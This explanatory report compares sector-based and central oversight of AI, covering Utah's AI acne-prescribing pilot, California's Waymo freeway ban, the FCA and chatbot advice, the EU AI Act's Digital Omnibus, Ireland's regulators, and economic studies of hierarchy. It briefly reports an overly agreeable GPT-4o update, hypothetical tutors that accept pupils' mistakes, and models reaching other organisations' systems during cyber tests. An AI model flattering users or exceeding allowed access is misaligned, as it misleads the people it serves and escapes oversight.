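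AI could weaken these controls by speeding up the early stages or by finding ingredients that aren't on any control list. Wang and colleagues think physical barriers will probably hold up better than keeping knowledge secret. Cyberattacks face fewer physical barriers, because a model can both write the attack and carry it out. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reached other organisations' systems during tests, there was no laboratory to inspect or supplier to license.

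### An acne prescription and a closed freeway

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as a state-monitored programme in which patients don't see a doctor in person. It was one of three new health pilots, and the others deal with prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

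*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a service whose work physicians review in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

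Setting these terms required detailed knowledge of acne. Creams and gels are usually the safer treatments, whereas isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. A physician can also recognise a rash that only looks like acne. A general test of medical knowledge would show whether a model could name the treatments, but not which mistakes a patient could safely live with for a week.

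Choosing the 100- and 500-patient thresholds involves statistics as well as medicine. If one patient in 33 received a seriously wrong prescription, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such error in the first 100. After 500 patients without an error, the state could be about 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream but far too high for a heart drug. Because the stages count patients rather than software versions, if an update changed the system after the 500th patient, the state would probably detect the change only through the weekly sample, unless it restarted the count.

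Utah is only partly an example of sector regulation, because since 2024 it has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax existing rules for trials in different fields. But the limits in the acne pilot are medical, and physicians do the checking.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, and then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

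To see the danger at roadworks, where people may be standing in a traffic lane and cones replace the painted lines, officials had to understand how crews close a freeway and how police control traffic. They also had to treat a near miss as a warning, because the injury figures gave little cause for concern. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, but an average like that is a poor measure of the risk at roadworks. The restriction was also narrow enough that, a week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A ban on the software as a whole would have stopped those rides.

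Waymo's system only drives, so it resembles the older kind of AI, for which most people already accepted sector oversight. The case shows that specialists can find a dangerous use and restrict it quickly, but not that they could trace a fault to a model that is also used in hospitals and banks.

Both decisions came from states, but the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. States could still enforce general laws against fraud or to protect children, but they should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it. Driving on a freeway is lawful without AI, so a company could argue that a restriction like California's should be overridden. States license both doctors and drivers, so a policy that relies on existing expertise while limiting the states would lose some of that expertise.

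### When the developer is out of reach

Mills supports Britain's reliance on existing rules and gives the clearest account of where this approach falls short. A firm needs the FCA's permission to carry on a specified activity, such as giving personal investment advice, as a business. A general-purpose chatbot can tell someone what to do with a pension without clearly carrying on any specified activity. In the FCA's view, such chatbots fall outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it.

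The gap matters because people already use chatbots for financial advice. In Mills's research, about 26% of consumers trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for this, nearly three times the share who use traditional advisers. EconoTimes reports on a survey that described someone getting investment advice from such a tool. Only 40% of the 5,026 consumers surveyed knew that there was no formal route to compensation. In another survey, of people aged 18 to 40 interested in investing, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that regulation covered financial information from AI.

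Regulated firms complain that they can't offer the same personal recommendations as the chatbots without meeting rules that don't apply to the chatbots. If the FCA tightened those rules, it could push more customers towards the tools it doesn't regulate. Mills sees the tools as more than a threat because they could help many people who can't afford an adviser.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the problem within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. It could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend its remit or leave things as they are. Some critics think it already has the power to act. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, disputes the FCA's reading of the law in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). Hughes reports in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (2026) that members of the House of Lords challenged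 the regulator over ChatGPT in September.

The FCA's response in October showed how little it can do at present. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that it was taking up six of Mills's seven recommendations and asked the makers of general-purpose tools for clear and consistent disclaimers, but the FCA set no deadline. It would have much stronger powers to act against a bank that misled its customers in the same way.

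Mills also warns that lenders using the same model might all turn away the same kind of customer, or all lose their service in one outage. Even if every firm followed the FCA's rules, the regulator would miss this danger because "none of it is visible firm by firm", Mills writes. The FCA could look for such patterns across finance, and Rusu wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses. But the FCA cannot see what happens in hospitals or schools. Bill Gates has warned that individual regulators may overlook risks that span several sectors, according to MLex's *Gates’s call for AI coordination tests UK’s sector-led model*.

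One answer is to widen sector regulators' powers. British financial regulators can already oversee outside suppliers whose failure would threaten the whole financial system, and Mills wants the government to extend those powers. Mills also wants the FCA to work more closely with the Bank of England and with the regulators for data protection, competition and communications, and calls such coordination "an imperative" because Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. Mills supports the sector approach and would leave decisions with the existing regulators, but wants more information shared between sectors.

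### Unequal regulators and conflicting demands

The FCA is probably one of the better-equipped sector regulators. It has an AI Lab and a testing scheme that NVIDIA supports, and it pays for its work with fees from the firms it regulates. Kirk and colleagues report that Mills still wants the lab to grow, so that the FCA can form its own view of models and rely less on what developers tell it. An education authority with a few inspectors and no engineers would depend on developers far more. The White House framework would do little to reduce such dependence in the United States, because it requests the technical skill to understand frontier models only for agencies concerned with national security.

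This unevenness partly weakens the claim that sector regulators know best. They usually know their own field, but they may not know enough about AI to see why a product has started to fail. A central team could lend them engineers without taking over their decisions, although it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

Several regulators can also make hard-to-reconcile demands on the same product. The FCA encourages firms to check whether AI treats different groups of customers fairly. A lender may need information about ethnicity or disability to check this, but data protection law discourages it from collecting that information. The White House makes a related complaint about the states, warning of "fifty discordant" sets of AI rules. A product overseen by a dozen federal regulators could face a milder version of this problem.

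Product builders can settle many of these conflicts themselves. A tutoring product can hold back an answer so that the pupil has to work it out, while a hospital product running on the same model answers at once. Conflicts are harder to settle when regulators disagree about the model the products share. Suppose an update improves diagnosis but makes tutoring products accept more of pupils' mistakes. The health regulator would want the developer to keep the update, and the education authority would want it withdrawn. The developer could offer both versions for a while, but that wouldn't help if the old one had a security flaw. Neither regulator has the authority to weigh patients' interests against pupils', so the developer would end up choosing.

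## Arrangements that divide the work between a centre and the sectors

Some people would have a central body oversee general-purpose models and sector regulators oversee their uses. Rules would govern how the two levels share information and settle disputes. If a health regulator wanted to keep a model update and an education authority wanted it withdrawn, the central body could decide between them because it would have authority over the model.

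Dividing the work puts scarce testers and early access to models in one central office, and leaves judgements about patients and borrowers to people who know health care and lending. But a product's behaviour depends on both the model and how it is used. When a tutoring app starts agreeing with pupils' mistakes, nobody can tell at first whether the model or the app developer's additions caused it, or which authority should act. The EU had to set the boundary between the authorities' responsibilities in law, and it changed that boundary in July 2026.

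### The EU's dividing line

The AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, sole power to supervise general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, supervise most of the AI systems built on those models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how supervision is divided between them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office's new powers date from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks such laws.

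The AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Office also has sole responsibility if the system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company made both the system and the model:

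- systems related to products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and machinery;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, within limits set by Article 74(6) of the Act;
- systems for the administration of justice.

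These exceptions exist mainly because specialist supervisors already work in the fields concerned. The exceptions do not cover the very large platforms and search engines.

The financial exception may be narrow, because it covers systems "provided by" financial institutions, and in the Act a provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. Read literally, the exception applies only when a bank or its group has developed both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, which few banks do. But AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the exception as covering systems "used by" financial institutions, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) summarises it in a similar way. On that reading, a banking supervisor would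 keep responsibility for any loan product a lender uses, whoever made it.

### One update under two owners

If the developer releases the update that makes its model too agreeable, the fault can reach the hospital, the lender and the school through products that use the model. Which authorities are responsible for the fault depends on whether the developer sells its own products to all three or three other firms built the products on its model.

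| Product | Sold by the model's developer | Built by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| School's tutor | AI Office | National authority |
| Lender's loan tool | AI Office on the literal wording; financial supervisor on the broader reading | Financial supervisor |
| Hospital's record summaries | National authority if the product is a medical device; otherwise AI Office | National authority |
| The model itself | AI Office | AI Office |

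When the model's developer also sells the tutor, the AI Office can examine the two together. It can order the developer to explain how they work and to keep documents, and it can inspect the developer's premises. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Office would have a good chance of tracing the tutor's behaviour to the update.

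The AI Office still wouldn't supervise every use. The school answers to a national authority, because the Office supervises a deployer only when the deployer also made the system or belongs to the same group as the company that did. The hospital's product may also fall outside the Office's remit if it counts as a medical device. That depends mainly on the software's intended purpose, so a tool that suggests diagnoses would probably count, while one that only tidies up notes might not.

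When other firms build products on a model, the AI Office oversees the model, and authorities in up to 27 countries oversee the products. People usually picture divided oversight this way, and it is the case in which a common cause of problems in several products is hardest to find. If a change to the model causes a problem in an AI tutor, the tutor's maker may not know that the model has changed, and the national authority may begin by investigating the maker.

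The boundary can also move without any change to the product. If the developer bought the tutoring company, supervision of the tutor would pass from a national authority to the AI Office. The reason is that when one group controls both the model and the product built on it, a single supervisor can demand both sets of documents, and neither firm can blame the other. Ownership is therefore a fair guide to who holds the information, though a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Wang and colleagues object to thresholds based on computing power on similar grounds.

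### Passing on information and settling disputes

EU law requires the makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. For most systems, the maker reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, which must notify the Commission. If the AI Office supervises the system, the maker reports to that office instead, and the office must promptly pass the information to an authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. For example, if an AI tutor supervised by the AI Office harmed a pupil in Portugal and its maker's European base was in Dublin, the office would have to inform an Irish authority. The European Parliament and Council did not add a matching duty to inform Portugal.

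Reports of serious incidents from every sector should therefore reach the Commission. However, the too-agreeable update would mostly cause problems that don't count as serious incidents, such as a pupil learning something false about evolution, or a doctor making a mistake that a second doctor catches.

A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises has to send the Office a request to act through its country's single point of contact, naming the company, the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers. OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty update after three days, but if a developer didn't withdraw one voluntarily, a school could use the tutor for a whole term before the national authority learned whether the AI Office would intervene.

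Under the EU AI Act, an authority investigating a high-risk product can ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model that it cannot get itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. It can also appoint experts from national authorities if those authorities agree, so it could borrow someone from a medicines regulator who can interpret a patient's file.

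Other rules restrict information sharing. The AI Office may use what it collects under its new investigative powers only to enforce the AI Act. The Commission can use information about a platform that it obtained under the Digital Services Act in an AI Act case only if the company agrees. These limits protect companies from officials who gather evidence for one purpose and use it for another, but they also make it harder to combine evidence from different fields.

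The EU's arrangement makes less provision for disputes. Before the AI Office restricts a system in a country or withdraws it from the market there, it must notify the national authority, and it must consult other authorities "where appropriate". Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. But no procedure lets a health regulator and an education authority take a disagreement about an update to someone who will weigh patients' interests against pupils'. The AI Office could act on the model if the developer had broken the rules for models. These rules cover matters such as transparency, copyright and cybersecurity, with further duties for models that carry systemic risk. An update that makes a model better at diagnosis and worse at teaching might not break any of them, in which case the developer would still choose which use to favour.

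The Omnibus also moved some work to the sectors. The Commission can now exempt products from particular requirements of the AI Act if their own safety laws give equivalent protection. The change goes further for machinery. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few articles of the Act directly to products in the category that now includes machinery. The Commission must instead write the safeguards for high-risk AI into machinery law by August 2028.

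The EU has settled who supervises high-risk AI systems, but most of the rules for those systems have not yet taken effect, so nobody can judge how well these arrangements work. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many used in lending and education, begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

### Ireland's fifteen authorities

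Each EU country chooses its own national authorities. Spain created a dedicated agency for supervising AI, whereas Ireland gave the work mainly to existing bodies. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025) lists 15 of them, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the rail regulator. The department's principle is that any new regulatory task must match a body's existing remit and expertise. There were still 15 in August 2026, when an Irish Times editorial (2026) described Ireland as "spreading the burden widely".

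The AI Office of Ireland, a new body separate from the EU's AI Office, coordinates the country's sector regulators. The president signed the law establishing the office on 21 July, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council and had also worked for the utilities regulator. The minister approved a chair and six other board members in August, according to the department's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026).

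According to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, by Irish parliament researchers Lynch and Davis (2026), the office coordinates the authorities, helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal experts. It also runs a forum where they cooperate and keeps a register of serious incidents and prohibited AI practices. Lynch and Davis were describing the bill, which parliament passed without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026).

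Ireland has centralised much of the information and some of the expertise, while the sector authorities remain responsible for decisions and enforcement. For example, a small railway regulator could borrow an engineer without giving up control of railway cases. The minister can direct the office to follow government AI policy, except when it coordinates authorities, shares information, arranges expertise or deals with fines.

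Lynch and Davis list no function that would let the office overrule an authority, so it could bring two regulators together but not settle a dispute between them. They also don't include the model on which each product runs in the register's listed contents. If the health and financial authorities reported incidents with a common cause, the office would have both reports but might have to ask several companies before it found that cause.

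The list of 15 is also uneven. It includes several transport bodies but no regulator of schools, so an authority whose main expertise lies elsewhere would have to judge the tutor. The Ombudsman for Children is one of nine bodies that Ireland has named to protect fundamental rights. These bodies can request documents about high-risk systems, and some of them are also among the 15 authorities that enforce the Act, but the Ombudsman is not. The Health Service Executive is among the 15 and also runs public hospitals, so it could be supervising the sort of product it uses.

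Ireland's arrangements matter to the rest of the EU because many of the world's leading model developers are based there, according to Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI. Incident reports that the EU's AI Office passes to a developer's home country would often go to Ireland, and someone there would have to decide which of the 15 authorities should see them.

### Sector rules without a centre

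Most countries have much less law on general-purpose AI models than the EU does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer. The sample includes Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, as well as the EU and two of its members, France and Germany.

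Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and checking claims about them, imposing bans and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, often using a model to help extract provisions. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

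Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required companies to evaluate the models they developed. Several had set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies had the power to act on their findings.

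The 22% figure counts provisions without weighing them, so one article backed by large fines counts the same as a paragraph of guidance. It also leaves out defence, court rulings and most voluntary commitments by companies. An old mandate can still be strong, as the FCA's powers over British lenders show. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers divided the texts into provisions.

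Most of these jurisdictions have sector rules but no central body that can compel a developer to do anything. The duties they do impose fall on deployers, buyers, online platforms and firms that regulators already supervised. Bans on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do, so enforcement often cannot begin until harm has occurred.

These countries might hope to benefit from the EU's oversight of models, and Schwab and colleagues set out opposing arguments about whether they would. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because all of them use the same model, which is the expensive part. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both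 could be right about different rules. A safer model would protect a school in Nairobi as well as one in Paris, but documentation given only to European customers would not help a Kenyan regulator trace a fault.

Even strong reporting laws leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues (2026), whose work Schwab's team discusses, compared California's rules for frontier developers with the EU's and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. Schwab's team found the same gaps across its sample. A country that copied the EU's reporting rules could therefore still miss a model update that caused minor harm in thousands of places.

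### When rules cover only the product builder

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that regulating only the companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model can make products less safe. The paper uses a mathematical model with three players: a regulator, a "generalist" that develops the AI model, and a "specialist" that adapts it into a product for one field.

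The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the product builder or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer builds the model to some level of safety, and the product builder can add more. If either company rejects the deal, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the model's safety *s*₀ and the finished product's safety *s*₁. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, the developer's share is *δ*, and the cost of adding safety rises with its square:

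- developer's profit = *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²
- product builder's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

A small example shows how the mechanism works. Let revenue be 4 per unit of safety, let the companies split it equally, and set both cost factors, *c*₀ and *c*₁, to 1. The equations then give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Model's safety | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Product builder's profit |
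|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the product only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 for the product only | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | about 0 |
| 1.2 for the model only | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the model, 2.4 for the product | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without any rule, the product would reach a safety level of 2, but a minimum of 1.8 makes it less safe. Under the rule, the developer knows that the product builder must reach 1.8 whatever the model is like. By putting no effort into safety, the developer saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.4 in revenue. The product builder then has to do all the safety work, and its profit nearly disappears.

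A strict minimum for the product alone raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the product builder from abandoning the product. With minimums for both the developer and the product, the product is just as safe and both companies earn more than they would without rules. Each company would like the other to do more, and the rules commit them both to doing more.

This example fixes the revenue split, but in the full model the companies negotiate it after hearing the rules. Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring persists across a wide range of settings, if the developer would have invested something in safety without regulation and the product builder would have made a profit. In their own example, one developer supplies three product builders. A minimum for the product builders alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers the total safety of all three,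 while a minimum for the developer alone makes all three slightly safer.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that safety is a single quantity that either company can increase. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, if a model produces unsuitable stories for children, a product builder can add a filter. The builder is much less able to correct a model that has learned to agree with its users, and if it cannot make up the shortfall, the developer gains less by leaving the work to it. The result also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, but pupils who like being told they are right may pay more for a less safe tutor.

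Enforcement in the model is also perfect, because the regulator can measure safety and strict penalties ensure that companies comply. Real tests are less reliable, and a company could pass them without meeting the minimum in practice. A developer that sells worldwide would probably not change its AI model because one small country imposed a weak rule on its own schools. Backfiring is more plausible if a large market, or many countries at once, regulate only the product builders, and the survey by Schwab and colleagues suggests that many countries are moving in roughly that direction.

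The argument supports rules at both levels, but not necessarily separate authorities to set them. In the model, a single regulator sets both minimums, so the model cannot show whether a central body and a dozen sector regulators would choose minimums that fit together. If the sector regulators acted first and the central body took years to follow, product builders could spend those years under sector rules alone, the arrangement that backfires.

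### The same division inside companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example of central oversight within a developer. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that kept the committee within the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it.

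Under the framework for severe risks that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A board committee oversees the process but doesn't do the testing. The company uses the framework to track biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These risks can be assessed by examining the model, without knowledge of sectors such as lending or teaching.

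This also limits what the committee is likely to notice. It already had the power to delay releases when OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update. But that power is useful only if someone reports the problem, and no release test had revealed it.

Microsoft divides the work differently because it both builds AI and uses it in many products. In Gadinis's account, its engineering teams are the first of the three lines of defence and its central Office of Responsible AI is the second. The teams handle most products themselves but must refer any "sensitive use" to the central office. Microsoft's published criteria cover uses that could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

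Under these criteria, the central office would review a tool that helps a lender refuse loans, whoever trained the model, but not a tool that rewords emails. The EU's boundary depends largely on whether the same group developed the model and the product, whereas Microsoft's depends on what could happen to the people affected, which is closer to the purpose of oversight. But Microsoft's approach requires more judgement, because someone in the team has to recognise a sensitive case before the central office can review it.

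Microsoft's chief executive can also settle a referred dispute for the whole company. The health regulator and the education authority have no equivalent, unless a government or legislature is willing to take up a dispute about a single model update. The chief executive's decision can still be only as good as the information he or she receives, and the people who know most about a product usually work several levels below.

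## Does specialist knowledge reach a central body?

A school inspector who watches pupils use an AI tutor may notice that they have stopped checking its answers. Before a central body can act on this, the inspector has to describe it in a report, a superior has to pass the report on, and an official who has never seen the classroom has to decide how much it matters. Economists have studied this problem for decades, first in planned economies and later inside companies. Their theories describe several ways knowledge can fail to reach the people who decide, and researchers have used banks' loan files to measure how much of it is lost.

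### Why knowledge goes missing

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) opposed central economic planning because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A planner who receives only totals does not see how individual cases differ. *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) quotes Hayek on knowledge that "by nature cannot enter into statistics".

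Hayek argued that prices coordinate people who each know different things. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. AI oversight has no comparable signal, so a health regulator can't learn from prices that a model update it likes is harming pupils. Hayek's argument is still a reason to doubt a central body, but it doesn't show that separate regulators would coordinate well without one.

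Jeremy Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002) distinguishes hard information from soft. Hard information is easy to record and pass on as numbers, such as a company's audited profit. Soft information is judgement that loses meaning when someone passes it on, such as a loan officer's impression that a company's owner is honest. Stein argues that a hierarchy can discourage people from gathering soft information. A loan officer who expects a distant manager to disregard their impressions has little reason to spend a day visiting a company's factory. By the same logic, an education authority might gradually stop sending inspectors into classrooms if a central body took over its decisions and relied on test scores.

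Some of the information a central AI body needs is hard, such as which model a product runs on, when the developer updated it and how many complaints followed. With these facts, the body could make considerable progress in looking for a common cause. Judging whether a summary of a patient's records repeated a doctor's mistake or the doctor's good judgement depends on much softer information. The loss Stein describes would therefore do more damage to central decisions about particular uses than to a central search for shared faults.

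Specialists can also distort what they report because they want a different outcome from the central body. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein asks whether a manager should request a report from a better-informed but biased subordinate or let the subordinate decide. The paper builds on a model by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in which the subordinate can exaggerate without penalty and the manager knows this.

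Suppose the right level of strictness for a product could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A sector regulator knows the right level but always wants rules 0.1 stricter. The regulator would exaggerate if the centre took its reports at face value, and would exaggerate more if the centre discounted them. Under Crawford and Sobel's equations, the regulator can credibly convey no more than whether the right level is above or below 0.3. The centre then picks the middle of the reported range.

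| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The centre, with no report | 0.083 |
| The centre, after the regulator's report | 0.031 |
| The regulator | 0.010 |

The regulator's bias does more harm when the regulator reports to the centre than it would if the regulator made the decision. If the bias grew to 0.25, the centre would learn nothing from the report and would have to guess, but guessing would be better than letting the regulator decide only if the bias exceeded about 0.29. Dessein concludes more generally that a manager should delegate when the subordinate's bias is small compared with the manager's own uncertainty. The result assumes that nobody can check the report or punish a false one. A central body that could inspect a regulator's files would learn more.

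*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) gives a reason to doubt the usual reply that sectors sharing a model need someone to coordinate them. It models an organisation with two divisions, whose managers must each suit their decisions to local conditions while keeping them compatible with the other's. As compatibility becomes more important, the managers talk more honestly to each other but less honestly to headquarters, because each exaggerates to pull headquarters' compromise in their own favour. Leaving decisions with the divisions can therefore work better even when coordination matters a great deal, provided each manager cares enough about the other's results.

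The theory fits some AI questions well. For example, health and education regulators could probably agree on a common incident-reporting form without a higher authority. It fits model updates less well, because the two divisions in the theory can make slightly different decisions, whereas a developer that keeps one version of a model has to keep or withdraw an update for everyone.

### An illustration with numbers

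A simple hypothetical calculation compares the error from a central body's ignorance of local conditions with the error from a sector regulator's narrow view. Let *S* be the variance in the best decision from place to place. A central body learns a share *k* of that variation, so its expected squared error is (1 − *k*)*S*. A sector regulator knows local conditions perfectly but ignores spillovers, the harm that its decisions cause in other sectors. Its decision is therefore wrong by an amount *b*, and its squared error is *b*².

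With *S* = 4 and *b* = 1, the results are:

| Share the centre learns (*k*) | Centre's error | Sector regulator's error | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Sector regulator |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | Centre |

The centre does better than the sector regulator when *k* exceeds 1 − *b*²/*S*. If local conditions varied four times as much (*S* = 16), the centre would need to learn roughly 94% of the variation. If *S* were only 1, it would do as well as the regulator while knowing nothing about local conditions.

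In AI oversight, *k* is the share of the relevant differences between hospitals, lenders and schools that a central body understands. It depends on what inspectors write down, whether anyone reads it, and whether the reader has worked in the field. *b* depends on how much of a decision's effect falls outside the regulator's own field. It would be small for a rule about which acne creams an AI system may prescribe, but could be large for a model update that helps hospitals and harms pupils.

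A central body can also pass information down to sector regulators. If it told the health regulator about the harm to pupils, and this halved *b* to 0.5, the regulator's error would fall to 0.25 and the central body would need a *k* above 0.94 to do better. Telling one regulator about one spillover is often easier than learning the local conditions of every hospital. But telling the regulator helps only if its legal duties allow it to take pupils into account.

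The calculation treats *k* and *b* as independent, but Dessein's theory connects them. In the example with a bias of 0.1, the regulator's report gives the centre a *k* of about 0.63, and a larger bias would reduce it. The more a sector regulator's aims differ from the centre's, the more the centre would like to take over and the less it can learn from the regulator's reports. The calculation also assumes that the central body has no bias, which critics of industry funding and presidential control would dispute. It also treats errors of strictness and leniency as equally bad, although delaying a useful product is rarely as bad as missing a cancer.

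### What managers do with a loan officer's judgement

Nobody has measured *k* for an AI regulator. Bank lending offers the closest detailed evidence, because loan officers record both hard facts and impressions. Researchers can check whether the person who approved the loan used those impressions, and often whether the borrower repaid.

Liberti and Mian studied all 424 corporate borrowers of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each company, a loan officer collected audited figures and graded 18 less tangible qualities, such as the professionalism of its managers. Loans were approved at one of five levels, from the loan officer up to senior managers who were sometimes outside the country. The bank's credit manual determined the level before the officer began assessing a company, so the officer's opinion couldn't affect who made the decision.

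At the two lowest levels, a company that scored one standard deviation higher in the officer's judgement received about 50% more credit. At the three highest levels, the same gap in scores had almost no effect on the loan. The audited figures had almost no separate effect at the lower levels, but at the higher levels a score one standard deviation better was associated with more than twice as much credit. The pattern persisted when Liberti and Mian compared companies assessed by the same officer and allowed for the rules that sent some loans to higher levels. The most subjective grades, such as a management's ability to act decisively, lost more influence than those that an outsider could partly check.

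This shows that senior managers used local judgement less, but not that they made worse decisions. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between loans approved at high and low levels. Those outcomes are a poor test of their decisions, though, because Argentina's 2001 economic crisis ruined sound companies along with weak ones.

*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) gives stronger evidence of harm. It followed about 2,000 branches of a state-owned Indian bank from 1999 to 2006. Under a fixed rule, a branch whose deposits and loans stayed above a threshold for two years gained a more senior head and an extra layer of management, and a branch that stayed below its threshold lost a layer. About 500 branches changed. The study covered only small loans, under about $11,000, which a junior manager could approve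 both before and after the change. Where a layer was added, a senior colleague could now overrule that manager.

They compared the reorganised branches with others that hadn't changed, and the results held among branches in the same district and quarter. An extra layer reduced new lending by 9.9%. The share of lending that fell at least 60 days behind within a year rose by 1.4 percentage points from an average of 4.2%, an increase of about a third. Loan sizes also became more uniform, as one would expect if managers were less able to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The branches showed no sign of these changes before they were reorganised.

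Larger loans improved, because the branch could now approve loans it had previously sent to a regional office. This supports the same explanation, since the decision had moved closer to the borrower. Within the branches, the improvement didn't make up for the losses on small loans, although the bank as a whole became more profitable over the period. Senior offices may have used the time they saved for other work, but Skrastins and Vig had no comparable bank to test this against.

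The two studies differ on how much physical closeness helps. In Argentina, the loan officer's judgement kept its influence when the approving manager worked in the same branch. In India, lending suffered even though the extra manager was in the same branch. The Indian borrowers were individuals borrowing for the first time, while the Argentine ones were large companies with audited accounts, so a second manager in India probably had more to misunderstand. The harm was smaller for borrowers who already had a record with the Indian bank.

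An extra layer did less damage in Indian states with more corruption. Where reported bribery for banking services was highest, at 39% of those surveyed, the estimated harm disappeared or became a benefit. Knowledge is lost when decisions are made further away, but dishonest officials also have less freedom to act. A central body could similarly help if a sector regulator had grown too close to the companies it oversees, even if the central staff understood the field less well.

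### Forms, signatures and familiar colleagues

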